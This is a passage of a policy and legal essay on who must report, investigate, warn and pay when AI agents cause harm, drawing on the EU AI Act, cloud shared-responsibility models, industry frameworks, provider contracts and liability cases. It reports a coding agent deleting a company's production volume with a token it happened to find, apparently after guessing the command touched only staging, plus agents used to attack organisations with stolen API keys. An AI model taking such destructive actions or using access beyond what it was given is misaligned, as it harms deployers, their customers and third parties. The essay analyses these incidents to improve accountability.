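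Article 73 does not yet require anyone in this example to file a report. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. In July, however, the European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), citing delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, now gives the starting date as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety laws.

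Even in 2028, the hospital's agent would probably fall outside Article 73. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists systems that triage emergency patients and systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for healthcare, but not ordinary appointment booking. Hospitals are also absent from the entry for critical infrastructure, which covers digital infrastructure, road traffic, water, gas, heating and electricity.

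If the agent also ranked emergency patients, it would probably be high-risk, and the software company would have to report a serious incident. The company could send an incomplete report first. It would also have to investigate, and until it had told the authorities, it could not change the agent in a way that could hide the cause. This rule makes sense for agents, because a developer's natural reaction is to rewrite the prompt immediately.

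If the model provider had built the agent itself, a new provision would in most cases require it to report to the AI Office, which could also order it to keep relevant data. When different companies make the model and the agent, a national authority that can't get information about the model can ask the AI Office for help. The Office then has up to 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. By then, the provider could have deleted the session under its standard terms, so the authority should ask at the start for the session to be preserved.

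Other laws are more likely to require a report about the wiped bookings, but mainly from the hospital. Under the GDPR, accidental loss of personal data is a breach, even if the data is later restored from a backup. The hospital would have to tell its data protection authority within 72 hours unless the loss was unlikely to put patients at risk. The software company, as the hospital's processor, would have to tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay. EU cybersecurity law may also require the hospital to send an early warning within 24 hours if the disruption was significant. The accident could therefore lead to two reports to regulators, neither from the model provider. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that the Commission's draft guidance covers how Article 73 fits with other EU reporting duties.

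### What a report should contain

A report helps only if the recipient can act on it. Sidhu and colleagues propose a template in which the reporter sends a short initial report and adds detail in follow-ups. The reporter describes what the system did before suggesting a cause, and marks dates and the extent of harm as known, estimated or unknown.

In the hospital case, the first report might list the time of the deletion as known, the number of affected patients as estimated and the cause as unknown. It would name the model and version, describe the agent's access to the booking system, and record that the affected patients had never used the agent. A later report could add that the software had shortened a list of appointments before sending it to the model, if that turned out to be the cause.

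The template covers each system that may have contributed, which suits agents well because the fault could lie in the model, the agent software or the database. It would also help to include the message ID of the harmful exchange and the date when the provider will delete that exchange. Without these, the best evidence may be gone before the recipient looks for it.

Sidhu and colleagues also describe a disagreement about how much companies should report. Some researchers want to require companies to report every incident and near miss, because small failures can reveal a larger pattern. If a hospital's agent nearly deletes the bookings on three nights, for example, other hospitals need to know. But regulators that receive thousands of trivial reports may overlook an urgent one. A reasonable compromise would be for companies to report each case of serious harm promptly and to report near misses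 as occasional totals, with a few detailed examples.

### Is there a duty to warn?

The argument that providers should warn victims resembles the argument that therapists should. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student in Berkeley, killed Tatiana Tarasoff after telling a university psychologist that he intended to. Campus police had detained him briefly, but nobody warned her. California's Supreme Court ruled in 1976 that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim. This can mean warning the victim or calling the police.

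The duty depends heavily on whether there is an identifiable victim to warn. In 1980 the same court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender after he threatened to kill an unspecified child in his neighbourhood. The court thought a general warning to every local parent would have done little good.

Leaving legal liability aside, the comparison with therapists works as an ethical argument for some agent incidents but not others. Anthropic could not reasonably have foreseen the PocketOS deletion from a routine coding task, and it had no way to identify the travellers who would arrive at rental counters. The comparison fits the case of the hacktivist who attacked 42 organisations with stolen API keys much better, because once Anthropic had found those attacks, it no longer needed to predict anything and could identify many of the targets from the commands.

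A provider differs from a therapist in ways that weaken the case for a broad duty to warn. A therapist has usually met the patient and can ask another question. The provider may have only a fragment of text from a stranger's software, which could come from a real attack, an authorised test or a novel. It also handles far more conversations. In the earlier example of a provider with 10 million runs a day, two rounds of automated checks left about 86 real alerts and 100 false ones each day. If the provider sent all of them to the police, it would make about 36,500 false reports a year. People with something private to discuss would have good reason to avoid its models, and some would move to downloaded models that nobody monitors.

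The harm a false alarm does depends on who receives it. If a provider mistakenly asks a company to check its logs for an intruder, an administrator loses perhaps an hour. If it mistakenly tells the police that a named person is about to kill someone, that person could be arrested or hurt. The provider should therefore need less certainty to warn a possible victim than to report a suspect.

A fair standard would be for the provider to warn a system's owner when it has evidence that an agent has entered or is attacking the system and it can identify the owner with modest effort. The provider should send the warning without waiting for its customer's reply, because the owner can start changing passwords while the provider is still finding out who the customer is.

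## What cloud providers' shared responsibility models can and cannot settle

Cloud companies faced similar questions long before model providers did. They run other people's software, sometimes learn of an attack before the victim does, and have to decide how much responsibility to take for a customer's problems. They usually answer with a shared responsibility model, a published division of security duties between the provider and its customers. Two industry groups adapted the idea to AI in 2026. Such a division is useful for deciding who should fix a fault, but it leaves many questions about evidence, help and warnings unanswered.

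### Security "of" and "in" the cloud

The best-known version is AWS's *Shared Responsibility Model*. AWS (Amazon Web Services) takes responsibility for security "of" the cloud, meaning the buildings, hardware, networks and software that run its services. The customer takes responsibility for security "in" the cloud, meaning whatever it puts there and how it sets it up. The line moves with the service:

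| What the customer buys | What the provider looks after | What the customer looks after |
|---|---|---|
| A rented virtual machine, such as Amazon EC2 | Buildings, hardware, the software that divides a computer into virtual machines | Operating system, applications, firewall settings, data, permissions |
| A managed service, such as the file store Amazon S3 | The same, plus the operating system and platform | Data, encryption choices, permissions |
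| Finished software, such as hosted email | The same, plus the application | Data, user accounts, permissions |

The customer is responsible for permissions in every row of the table. A model API falls somewhere in the middle, because the provider runs the model and the customer builds an agent on it.

AWS also describes "shared controls", where both sides have the same kind of duty for different parts of the system. For example, AWS patches its own infrastructure and the customer patches the operating system on its rented machines.

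### What cloud companies do beyond the line

AWS runs an abuse desk that takes reports from anyone, including people without an AWS account. Someone whose server is under attack from an AWS address can send the address, the times of the attack and a log extract. AWS forwards the complaint to the customer using that address and asks what the customer has done about it. A customer that doesn't reply within 24 hours risks losing the machine or the whole account. The victim normally doesn't learn the customer's name, and AWS doesn't have to read the customer's data to pass on the complaint.

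AWS also steps in when a customer leaks one of its access keys. Programs scan public code on GitHub for such keys, and when they find one, AWS restricts it and tells the customer to replace it. The restriction blocks actions thieves favour, such as creating new users or starting expensive machines, but leaves the key working for many other purposes so that the customer's applications don't suddenly fail.

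That is less severe than the suspensions that cut off whole companies from Claude. A model provider could respond to a stolen key similarly, by refusing requests from addresses the customer has never used while still accepting them from the customer's usual servers. AWS also takes both of its measures in response to something outside the customer's account, either a complaint or a publicly visible key, so they intrude on customers' privacy much less than general monitoring would.

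### The Capital One breach

In March 2019 Paige Thompson, a software engineer who had once worked for AWS, copied data on about 106 million people that the bank Capital One kept on AWS. The attack had four steps:

1. Thompson found a firewall that Capital One had misconfigured on a rented machine, and got it to pass on requests it should have refused.
2. Through the firewall, Thompson sent a request to the machine's metadata service, an internal AWS service that gives temporary credentials to software on the machine.
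3. The service returned the credentials of the firewall's own role. Capital One had allowed that role to list and read files in storage.
4. Thompson used the credentials to copy the files.

Under AWS's shared responsibility model, Capital One was responsible for the firewall settings and the role's permissions, and AWS said so when US senators asked about the breach. That is correct, but the metadata service belonged to AWS, which had designed it to answer any simple request from the machine. Google's and Microsoft's equivalents already required an extra line in each request, which an attacker usually can't add through a tricked firewall.

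In November 2019 AWS released a second version of the service that blocks most attacks of this kind. AWS left the old version available, so existing customers had to switch to the new one themselves.

AWS therefore still had to decide how much damage a single mistake like the customer's misconfiguration could do. Railway had faced a similar decision about whether to delay deletions made through its older API route. Dividing security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud assigns the mistake to the customer, but it doesn't settle whether the provider should have made that mistake less dangerous.

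Neither Capital One nor Amazon Web Services noticed the theft for almost four months. In July, an outsider emailed Capital One about a file on GitHub, and the bank was able to confirm the breach within two days because it had kept its own logs.

### The theft of US government email

In the summer of 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service, and the fault was on the provider's side. The hackers had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016. Microsoft's systems used such keys to prove that a user had logged in, so the hackers could forge that proof. A second flaw let them use the key to get into essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. They got into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, and downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone.

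*Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, concluded that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion and that its security culture was inadequate. Its account of how the victims discovered the intrusion matters more for model providers.

The State Department, not Microsoft, detected the hackers, about a month after the first known access. Its analysts had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", based on a log of access to mailbox contents. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers that paid for its premium audit service, and few if any of the other victims had bought it.

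Microsoft then switched on the fuller logs for the victims it had identified, but it couldn't give them records of earlier activity because it had never collected those records for customers on cheaper licences. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the hackers had taken its data on 21 June, but audit logs Microsoft provided later showed access from 6 June. British investigators couldn't verify Microsoft's account of earlier activity because the UK victims had also lacked the logs.

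A customer with zero data retention (ZDR) can have just as little evidence after an agent goes wrong. But the customer asked for that arrangement, while an organisation buying an email licence may not have realised what evidence it was giving up.

The Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to customers' business data, including access by their own staff, keep the logs for at least six months, and give them to customers at no extra charge. It also wanted logs to link all the tokens that come from one login, so that an investigator can follow an intruder from one action to the next. A run number on an agent's requests would let an investigator follow the agent in the same way.

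Six months is far longer than the 30 days for which model providers usually keep prompts, but the records aren't equivalent. A mailbox log can show that a program opened a message without showing its contents, whereas an abuse monitoring log contains the whole prompt. A closer equivalent to the mailbox log would be a list of each request's time, API key, model version and message ID, and the names of any tools the model called. For PocketOS, such a list might have shown only that the agent ran a command, but an investigator could still have used it to find out when that happened and which exchange to ask Cursor for.

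Better logs wouldn't have protected every victim. The State Department's alert had raised false alarms before, and the department needed three years' experience of odd mailbox activity to build it. The Board heard that few organisations studied this log in detail and that smaller ones would find it hard to do so.

Microsoft also had trouble warning victims. Some took the warnings for spam and ignored them. Congressman Don Bacon thought the email asking him to change his password looked suspicious, so he changed it without using the link. A month later, he learned from the FBI that hackers had been in his account. Legal restrictions at first kept Microsoft from telling government agencies which of their employees' personal accounts the hackers had entered, and Microsoft suggested that the government get a warrant. The Board proposed a distinctive phone alert for serious cases and said providers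 should check that victims have received their notices. A model provider that warns a stranger about an intruding agent should expect similar problems.

The Board also criticised Microsoft for a public statement in September 2023 about how the hackers had probably got the key. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence for an important part of this explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024. By comparison, Anthropic revised its explanation of its own test incidents in about six weeks.

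Eight days after disclosing the theft, Microsoft promised standard customers more than 30 types of log previously reserved for premium customers. Microsoft's *Expanding cloud logging to give customers deeper security visibility* also announced that it would keep standard customers' logs for 180 days by default instead of 90. Eleven of the new logs arrived that November, but the remaining 19 did not arrive until May 2024, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024). Microsoft described those 19, which included the Exchange logs, as a public preview. A US cybersecurity official later confirmed to Cybersecurity Dive that organisations were using the new logs to detect threats.

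### A duty to help with incidents

Microsoft's customers got whatever help Microsoft was able and willing to give, but financial firms in the EU can insist on help from their technology suppliers. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, sets out what banks, insurers and other financial firms must put in their contracts with these suppliers. Under Article 30(2), as reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, a supplier must assist when an incident involves its service, "at no additional cost, or at a cost that is determined ex-ante" (agreed beforehand).

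A bank that buys model access directly could probably rely on this rule, because DORA defines technology services broadly. If the bank's agent deleted customer records, the provider couldn't ignore the bank's request for help or set a new fee during the incident.

However, the rule doesn't define assistance, and help is of little use if the supplier has already deleted the session. Customers and suppliers can also disagree about the price. In EIOPA's *3370* (2025), a question submitted to the EU's insurance and pensions regulator, a company complained that a critical supplier wanted it to buy a "regulatory package" to cover work on incidents. The regulator rejected the question, which left the issue unresolved.

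The duty is also owed only to the other party to the contract. If the bank buys its agent from a software company, that company has to help, and the model provider is only its subcontractor. A bank customer whose records the agent deleted can't invoke the clause.

Even so, model providers could copy the idea for ordinary business customers fairly cheaply. A contract could promise a basic check of a single exchange, at a published price and by a stated deadline. PocketOS could then have asked Cursor to request that check.

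### Two frameworks for AI

Many companies haven't even decided who on their own staff is responsible for an agent. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026) reports a survey in which 28% of organisations held security or IT responsible when an agent did something unintended, 25% developers and 18% business or product owners. Another 15% were unsure.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026), approved in May, is an attempt to settle such questions in advance. It divides an AI system into five layers:

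- **AI Business & Usage:** the deploying organisation's policies, legal compliance and plans for incidents
- **AI Information:** the data involved, and who or what can reach it
- **AI Application:** the product built on the model
- **AI Platform:** the service that hosts and runs the model
- **AI Model Provider:** the training, testing and documentation of the model

The central principle is that each activity should have "exactly one accountable party", which has to answer for the result even if others do some of the work. In an accompanying article, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) names Anthropic, Meta, IBM and Cisco among the contributors, so at least one large model provider helped divide the responsibilities.

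The framework gives the model provider few duties after an incident:

| Task | Who has it | Wording | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging | Platform provider | "configurable log lifecycle controls" | How long to keep a session, and whether the customer can export it |
| Incident response | Deploying organisation | "maintaining incident response procedures" | Whether the model provider must help investigate |
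| Notification | Platform provider | "platform-level incident notification" | Whether this covers an agent's mistake when the platform is working normally |
| Known weaknesses | Model provider | "model version and vulnerability disclosures" | Whether a habit of risky guessing counts as a vulnerability |

A company that sells its own model through its own API is both the model provider and the platform provider, because the framework counts model API services as platforms. *An Anthropic Mapping for the AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (Chuvala, 2026) applies this to Claude. Under its mapping, Anthropic is accountable for the platform when a customer uses the direct API, and Amazon is when the customer uses Bedrock. This matches where the records are kept. Chuvala is a consultant who sells this kind of advice, and neither Anthropic nor the coalition has endorsed the mapping.

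The framework also lists what an agent's logs should contain, including its session, its tool calls with their settings, any human intervention and, "if available", the model's chain of reasoning. It treats these logs mainly as the responsibility of the application developer and the company that supplies the agent software. For many current models, only the model provider can access the full reasoning, but the provider has no clear duty to supply it as evidence.

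The coalition doesn't apply its one-party principle consistently. For the most autonomous agents, it gives the agent software company "shared accountability" with the application developer, even though these are the agents for which a victim would most want a single accountable party.

The Cloud Security Alliance, another industry body, followed in June with its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026). Agent 3SRM builds on an existing set of 247 security controls, which the alliance divides among five roles, including the model provider and the AI customer. It adds an "Agent Owner", who has "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions", including work that the agent hands to other agents.

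Holding one owner responsible is simpler for a victim than dividing responsibility among five layers, but it works only if somebody can find the owner. Scott Shambaugh never learned who was running the agent that attacked him. This approach could also be harsh, because PocketOS would presumably be the Agent Owner in its own case and would answer for the deletion even if Cursor's guardrails had a bug.

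The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) includes "inference logs", or records of a model's use, among the evidence to document for audits. An auditor uses these logs to check whether a company follows its own procedures, which is different from giving a customer the record of a session it needs. The underlying controls also cover logging and security incidents more generally. But neither group's list of roles includes affected third parties, so neither gives them a point of contact.

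### The PocketOS deletion, layer by layer

The coalition's own worked example is a chatbot that leaks personal data after an attacker feeds it hidden instructions. In that example the model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to the attack, the platform for isolating its tenants, the developer for the guardrails, and the deploying organisation for deciding what data the chatbot could reach. The same method gives this result for PocketOS:

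| Layer | Accountable party | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AI Business & Usage | PocketOS | Its newest accessible backup was three months old |
| AI Information | PocketOS | A powerful token was in a file the agent could read |
| AI Application | Cursor | Its guardrails didn't stop the command |
| AI Platform | Anthropic, or a cloud company if Cursor bought the model through one | Nothing known; the service returned the model's output as designed |
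| AI Model Provider | Anthropic | The model apparently guessed that the deletion would affect only staging |

This is useful because each party with a fault gets something specific to fix. It also makes it harder for Anthropic to blame everything on Cursor's settings, or for Cursor to blame the model.

Railway is not in the table because the layers describe the AI system, and Railway was the outside service on which the agent acted. The framework makes the application developer accountable for connections to data and tools, but nobody at Cursor had set up this one, which the agent made with a token it happened to find. Yet the delay Railway has since added is the change that would most clearly have prevented the loss.

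The framework's emergency measures wouldn't have helped much either. Its example table for human intervention allows about ten seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation, and the PocketOS deletion took nine seconds.

It is also hard to say how many activities there were. If "preventing a destructive command" is a single activity, the principle requires one accountable party, and the others could take less care, which would be dangerous because any one safeguard can fail. If it is several activities, such as training the model, checking its commands and limiting the token, each can have its own accountable party. But then the principle doesn't determine who should answer to a rental firm whose bookings were deleted. AWS's idea of shared controls suits this problem better, because both sides are expected to take precautions against the same danger.

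The division of accountability also depends on which of the framework's six levels of autonomy the deploying organisation assigns to the agent. At the lower levels, where a person starts each action, the user's organisation keeps most of the accountability. At the middle levels, where the agent works within guardrails, much of it moves to the application developer. Cursor can complete a line of code or work through a whole task, so it covers several levels, and a small company could easily choose the wrong one.

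### How far a model provider resembles a cloud host

A cloud host rents out machines that run the customer's program. If the program deletes a database, somebody working for the customer usually wrote the instruction or chose the software that contained it. But Claude Opus 4.6 produced the command that deleted the volume, without anyone at PocketOS or Cursor writing it, and Anthropic's training strongly influenced how the model deals with obstacles. Backslash Security similarly notes that a virtual machine doesn't "independently decide to call a third-party API".

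Anthropic can also change that behaviour for all its customers at once, whereas AWS can't rewrite its customers' programs. The change can be for the worse, and a customer that moves to a new model version may find that its agent behaves differently even though the customer's own code is the same. Chuvala therefore advises customers to have their contracts require notice of such changes.

These are good reasons to expect more of a model provider than of a company that rents out computers, but they don't make the provider responsible for everything an agent does. If the token at PocketOS had only been able to add and remove web domains, Railway would have rejected the same command from the model, and Anthropic had no way to limit the token's permissions.

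SiliconANGLE argues that cloud computing divided responsibility by layer of infrastructure, while agents spread authority along a chain of models, platforms, partners and customers. The PocketOS case fits that description well. In a chain, one company's choice changes how much harm another company's mistake can do, so a fixed division of responsibility between two parties will always fail to account for some of these effects.

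A more workable division would make the provider responsible for how often its model takes a certain kind of risk across many sessions, and the deployer responsible for what the agent could reach in any one of them. If a new version were twice as likely as the old one to delete things without checking, a customer who had one accident would be unlikely to notice the change. The provider could find it by running tests, but only the deployer knows that a particular storage volume holds the live bookings of several car rental firms.

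This division is imprecise because the agent software also affects the model's behaviour. In Anthropic's replays, for example, added clues made Claude Opus 4.7 more cautious. A provider that tests its model only with its own prompts could miss behaviour that appears with Cursor's prompts, so the two companies would have to test together.

### Blaming the customer

Critics complain that shared responsibility lets providers blame customers for mistakes that the providers' products make easy. The provider decides how responsibility is divided and understands its own system much better than a small customer does. The Cyber Safety Review Board was sympathetic to this complaint. It quoted the US government's 2023 cybersecurity strategy, which said that "end users bear too great a burden for mitigating cyber risks", and urged cloud companies to take accountability for their customers' security.

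For years, companies leaked files by accidentally making their Amazon S3 storage public. The settings were the customers' responsibility, so each leak counted as a customer's error. In April 2023, AWS began blocking public access to new storage by default. Customers were still responsible for their settings, but they now had to deliberately choose to expose their files. Railway's broad default tokens had the same weakness as the earlier S3 settings.

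Google Cloud promotes an alternative that it calls "shared fate". Google still expects customers to look after their own data and permissions, but it commits to helping them with secure default settings, tested templates for common systems and continuing advice. It has also worked with insurers to offer cover to customers that meet its security standards. The insurance is the most interesting part, because the customer has to show that its settings are safe before anything goes wrong. "Shared fate" is also a marketing phrase, and Google doesn't promise to bear its customers' losses.

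For a model provider, shared fate would mean supplying tools that are safe by default. Its kit for building agents could require approval for deletions and record a full trace of every run, with an option to turn either off. Many customers would find the approvals annoying, and experienced users of Claude Code often do without them. Tracing, which is currently off by default in Claude Code, has a much smaller downside because it doesn't interrupt anyone and the deployer can keep the record on its own systems.

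Such defaults help only people who use the provider's own software. PocketOS used Cursor, so better settings in Anthropic's tools would have made no difference. Shared fate is also offered only to customers. The 42 organisations that a hacktivist attacked with stolen API keys had no settings to improve and no contract under which to ask for help. Victims of an AWS customer can at least complain to AWS's abuse desk, but that desk is outside the shared responsibility model.

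## Who is legally liable, and whether helping adds to liability

A responsibility framework can help companies agree on who should fix a fault, but it doesn't determine who pays for the damage. The contract settles most of that between a provider and its customers. Anyone else who is harmed has to rely on tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, or on product liability law. No court appears to have ruled on whether a model provider is liable for an accident caused by a customer's agent, so lawyers have to reason from older rules and similar cases.

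### What the contracts promise

The big providers' standard terms make the customer responsible for what its agents do. A section of OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) requires users of OpenAI's own agent products to give clear instructions, set limits and review the agents' actions. ConductAtlas dates this section to 30 September. A company that builds its own agent on the API comes under OpenAI's general services agreement, which makes the customer responsible for everything that happens under its account.

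Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* have a similar clause about accounts. Google's December 2025 terms for *Gemini Enterprise*, a service for business users, make customers "solely responsible" for configuring and supervising agents and for all the agents' actions. ConductAtlas' *Gemini API Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary, reports the same rule for developers who use Google's API.

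The OpenAI entries in this table come from the May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Business Terms* gives the same 12-month cap for the January 2026 version. The Google entries come from Google's *Service Terms* for its cloud platform, and the limits for Anthropic's beta services come from its *Service Specific Terms*.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
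| Warranty | None; the service comes "as is" | The service will broadly match its documentation | None for pre-release products |
| Most the provider will pay in damages | 12 months' fees | 12 months' payments, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct | Set in the customer's main agreement |
| The same, for beta products | $1,000 or 12 months' fees, whichever is less | Nothing | $25,000 or the main cap, whichever is less |
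| Claims the provider will defend the customer against | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property, but not for pre-release products |
| Claims the customer must defend the provider against | Those related to its inputs or to prohibited uses | Those related to its applications, its content or a breach of the agreement | Set in the main agreement |

Suppose a company has paid Anthropic $6,000 over the past year, and the company's agent deletes records that cost $500,000 to rebuild. Anthropic's terms exclude compensation for lost data and lost business. If some other part of the loss qualified, the company could recover at most $6,000, even if Anthropic had been negligent. A court might refuse to enforce some of these limits, but a business customer can't count on that.

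The last two rows of the table describe indemnities, which are promises to cover someone else's legal bills and damages. The providers' indemnities cover a customer whose agent copies protected code, but not one whose agent deletes a database. The customer's indemnity to OpenAI is much broader. If an agent built on OpenAI's API damages a stranger's server and the stranger sues OpenAI, the company that built the agent may have to pay OpenAI's legal bills and any damages, with no cap.

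The customer's promise to Anthropic is narrower. It might not cover an accident during a permitted use, although Anthropic could argue that nearly everything an agent does is related to the customer's inputs. The promise doesn't apply if the claim arises from Anthropic's own fraud, wilful misconduct or violation of the law, but negligence isn't among these exceptions.

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promises in these documents to help investigate an incident. Anthropic's customers must answer its reasonable questions about their compliance with its usage policy, but Anthropic does not promise to answer theirs. Customers are in a stronger position when the incident involves personal data, because the GDPR requires a processor to help its customer deal with a breach. Financial firms in the EU also have their wider contractual right to assistance.

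A customer can lose evidence before the period for settling a dispute informally ends. Anthropic's terms give the two sides 45 days to settle before arbitration, and OpenAI's 2025 agreement gives them 60, but both companies usually keep prompts for only 30 days. A customer's first message to the provider should therefore ask it to preserve the session.

The contracts also affect how much legal risk a provider takes by stopping an agent. OpenAI may suspend a service to prevent a "Security Emergency", which includes a credible risk of harm to a third party and could easily cover a malfunction. Anthropic's grounds for suspension are mostly rule-breaking, legal problems and threats to its own services. An agent that is accidentally deleting its deployer's files doesn't clearly fit any of them. When Anthropic has grounds to suspend, its terms exclude liability for the resulting losses, so it takes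 less legal risk by stopping a suspected attacker than by stopping a malfunctioning agent. Anthropic could fix this by adding a sentence to its terms.

OpenAI's 2025 agreement also has an exception to confidentiality. After suspending or terminating a customer's access, OpenAI may share information about abusive content where this is reasonably necessary to protect a third party. If the customer's agent had attacked a server, the exception would probably allow OpenAI to warn the server's owner. It doesn't cover an accident that breaks none of OpenAI's rules.

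### People outside the contract

Normally, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. A traveller whose booking disappeared in the PocketOS deletion can't enforce any promise that Anthropic made to Cursor. PocketOS may not be able to either, since the account with Anthropic presumably belonged to Cursor. OpenAI's agreement expressly rules out claims by third parties.

Because the traveller is not a party to the contract, they never agreed to arbitration or to a liability cap of 12 months' fees, and can sue the provider in court for the full loss. But they have to show that the provider owed a legal duty to people it had never dealt with.

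Liability also depends on the kind of loss. US courts often refuse to award negligence damages to a stranger who has lost only money, with no injury or property damage. In 2019 California's Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses near a huge gas leak at Aliso Canyon, which had lost customers when residents moved away. The court worried that there would be no sensible way to limit liability, because an accident like that costs a great many people a little money. A traveller who paid for a taxi because the rental firm had lost a booking would face the same problem. A company whose server an agent has wiped has a better claim, though courts disagree about whether data counts as property.

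### Why the deployer is usually the first target

To win a negligence case, a victim has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to take reasonable care, and that this failure caused the harm. US courts sometimes judge reasonable care with a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, in a case about a barge that broke loose. Under the formula, a defendant is careless if it skips a precaution whose cost (*B*) is less than the probability of the accident (*P*) multiplied by the size of the loss (*L*), or *B* < *PL*.

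The deployer usually looks most likely to be liable under this test. It chose the agent, decided what the agent could access, and could often have prevented the accident by limiting an access token's permissions or requiring approval for deletions. It is also the company the victim is most likely to know about.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* is the best-known example of a deployer paying for its AI's mistake. In 2022 Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Air Canada's chatbot told him that passengers could apply for a bereavement discount after they had flown. The airline's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow this. When Moffatt asked for the discount, Air Canada refused and argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot had told him, in effect treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity.

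A tribunal in British Columbia called this "a remarkable submission" in its February 2024 decision. It found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website and had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and it ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. The tribunal handles small claims, so its decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. But the reasoning seems at least as strong for an agent, since a company that lets software act can hardly expect less responsibility than one that lets it answer questions. Moffatt didn't sue the supplier of the chatbot's software, so the tribunal had no reason to consider the supplier's share of the blame.

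California has since ruled out Air Canada's argument by statute. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system can't escape liability by arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Jer Crane wrote that the agent had acted "entirely on its own initiative". If a rental firm sued PocketOS, Cursor or Anthropic in California, the company couldn't use that as a defence.

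AB 316 doesn't make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that nobody could have foreseen it, or that another company was more to blame. PocketOS could blame Cursor's guardrails, and Anthropic could blame the stray token. The law prevents any of them from blaming the agent, so a court would have to divide responsibility among companies and people.

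### Can a victim sue the model provider?

A victim could argue that the provider was careless in making the model, for example by releasing a version it knew tended to delete things without checking. The victim could also argue that the provider should have stepped in while the agent was causing harm.

The argument about how the provider made the model is usually stronger, because courts readily accept that companies must take care with what they sell. But it is difficult to prove, because the victim would have to identify something a reasonable provider would have done differently and show that this would probably have prevented the accident. Replaying the session could help. If the newer version of a model deleted the volume in 40 of 100 replays and the older version in 5, that would be good evidence that something in the newer version contributed to the deletion.

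It is harder to hold a provider liable for failing to step in, because US law generally doesn't require anyone to rescue a stranger or control somebody else's behaviour. There are exceptions, such as the therapist's duty in *Tarasoff*, but no court appears to have extended them to a company that sells access to a model. A victim of the hacktivist who used stolen API keys would also have to explain why Anthropic should pay for a crime committed by someone it was trying to keep out.

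Two American cases are fairly close to this question, though neither involves a customer's agent. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the maker of a chatbot app, along with Google, after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of the claims to continue, including one that Google was liable as the maker of a component. The judge also treated the app as a product, at least for claims about its design. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided the claims. The ruling still shows that a company can't assume a court will dismiss such a claim just because somebody else ran the app.

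The other case is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software to screen applicants, and sued Workday, but not the employers, for discrimination. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case continue on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, in the legal sense of someone who acts on another's behalf. That theory depends on the wording of discrimination law, so it wouldn't help the owner of a deleted database. The ruling still suggests that courts will look at how much of a decision the customer has handed over to its supplier.

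### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, will give Europeans a clearer route to compensation. It makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they were careful, and it expressly counts software as a product, including software used over the internet. Each EU country has to write the directive into its own law, so some details will differ.

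Suppose a small company builds an agent on a large provider's model and sells it to people to tidy up their computers. In March 2027 the agent deletes a woman's only copies of ten years of family photographs, and a recovery firm charges €3,000 to get them back. She can claim against the seller. She may also be able to claim against the model provider, because the directive covers makers of defective components, and a component can be software or a digital service that the product needs in order to work. If both are liable, she can collect the whole €3,000 from either. Neither company can use its terms of service to limit what it owes her.

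The model provider would have a decent defence if the fault lay in how the customer designed the agent, for instance in a prompt to delete anything the model didn't recognise. Disputes about agents would therefore often depend on whether the prompt or the model was to blame.

The directive deals with this partly through rules on evidence. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make the claim plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. If the defendant refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. A court can also presume a defect, or a link between the defect and the harm, if technical complexity makes the case too difficult for the claimant to prove and the claim is likely to be true. Both rules would help a claimant who has no access to the model's hidden reasoning.

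But the directive doesn't require companies to keep logs in case someone sues, and a provider that deleted the session on its normal schedule hasn't refused to disclose anything.

The directive covers less of the harm agents cause than its headline suggests. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, property damage, or the loss of data they don't use for work. PocketOS couldn't claim for its database. The law professor who lost a syllabus and a year of lecture notes couldn't have claimed for them, even in Europe, because they were for work. The directive also doesn't cover lost money or time on their own, so a traveller left without a car couldn't claim for those.

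Lawyers will also argue about whether a model's release date puts it under the old rules or the new ones. A model released in October 2026 may stay under the old rules from 1985, under which lawyers disagreed about whether software was a product. This problem should fade within a year or two because providers replace their models so often.

### Proposals to make developers pay

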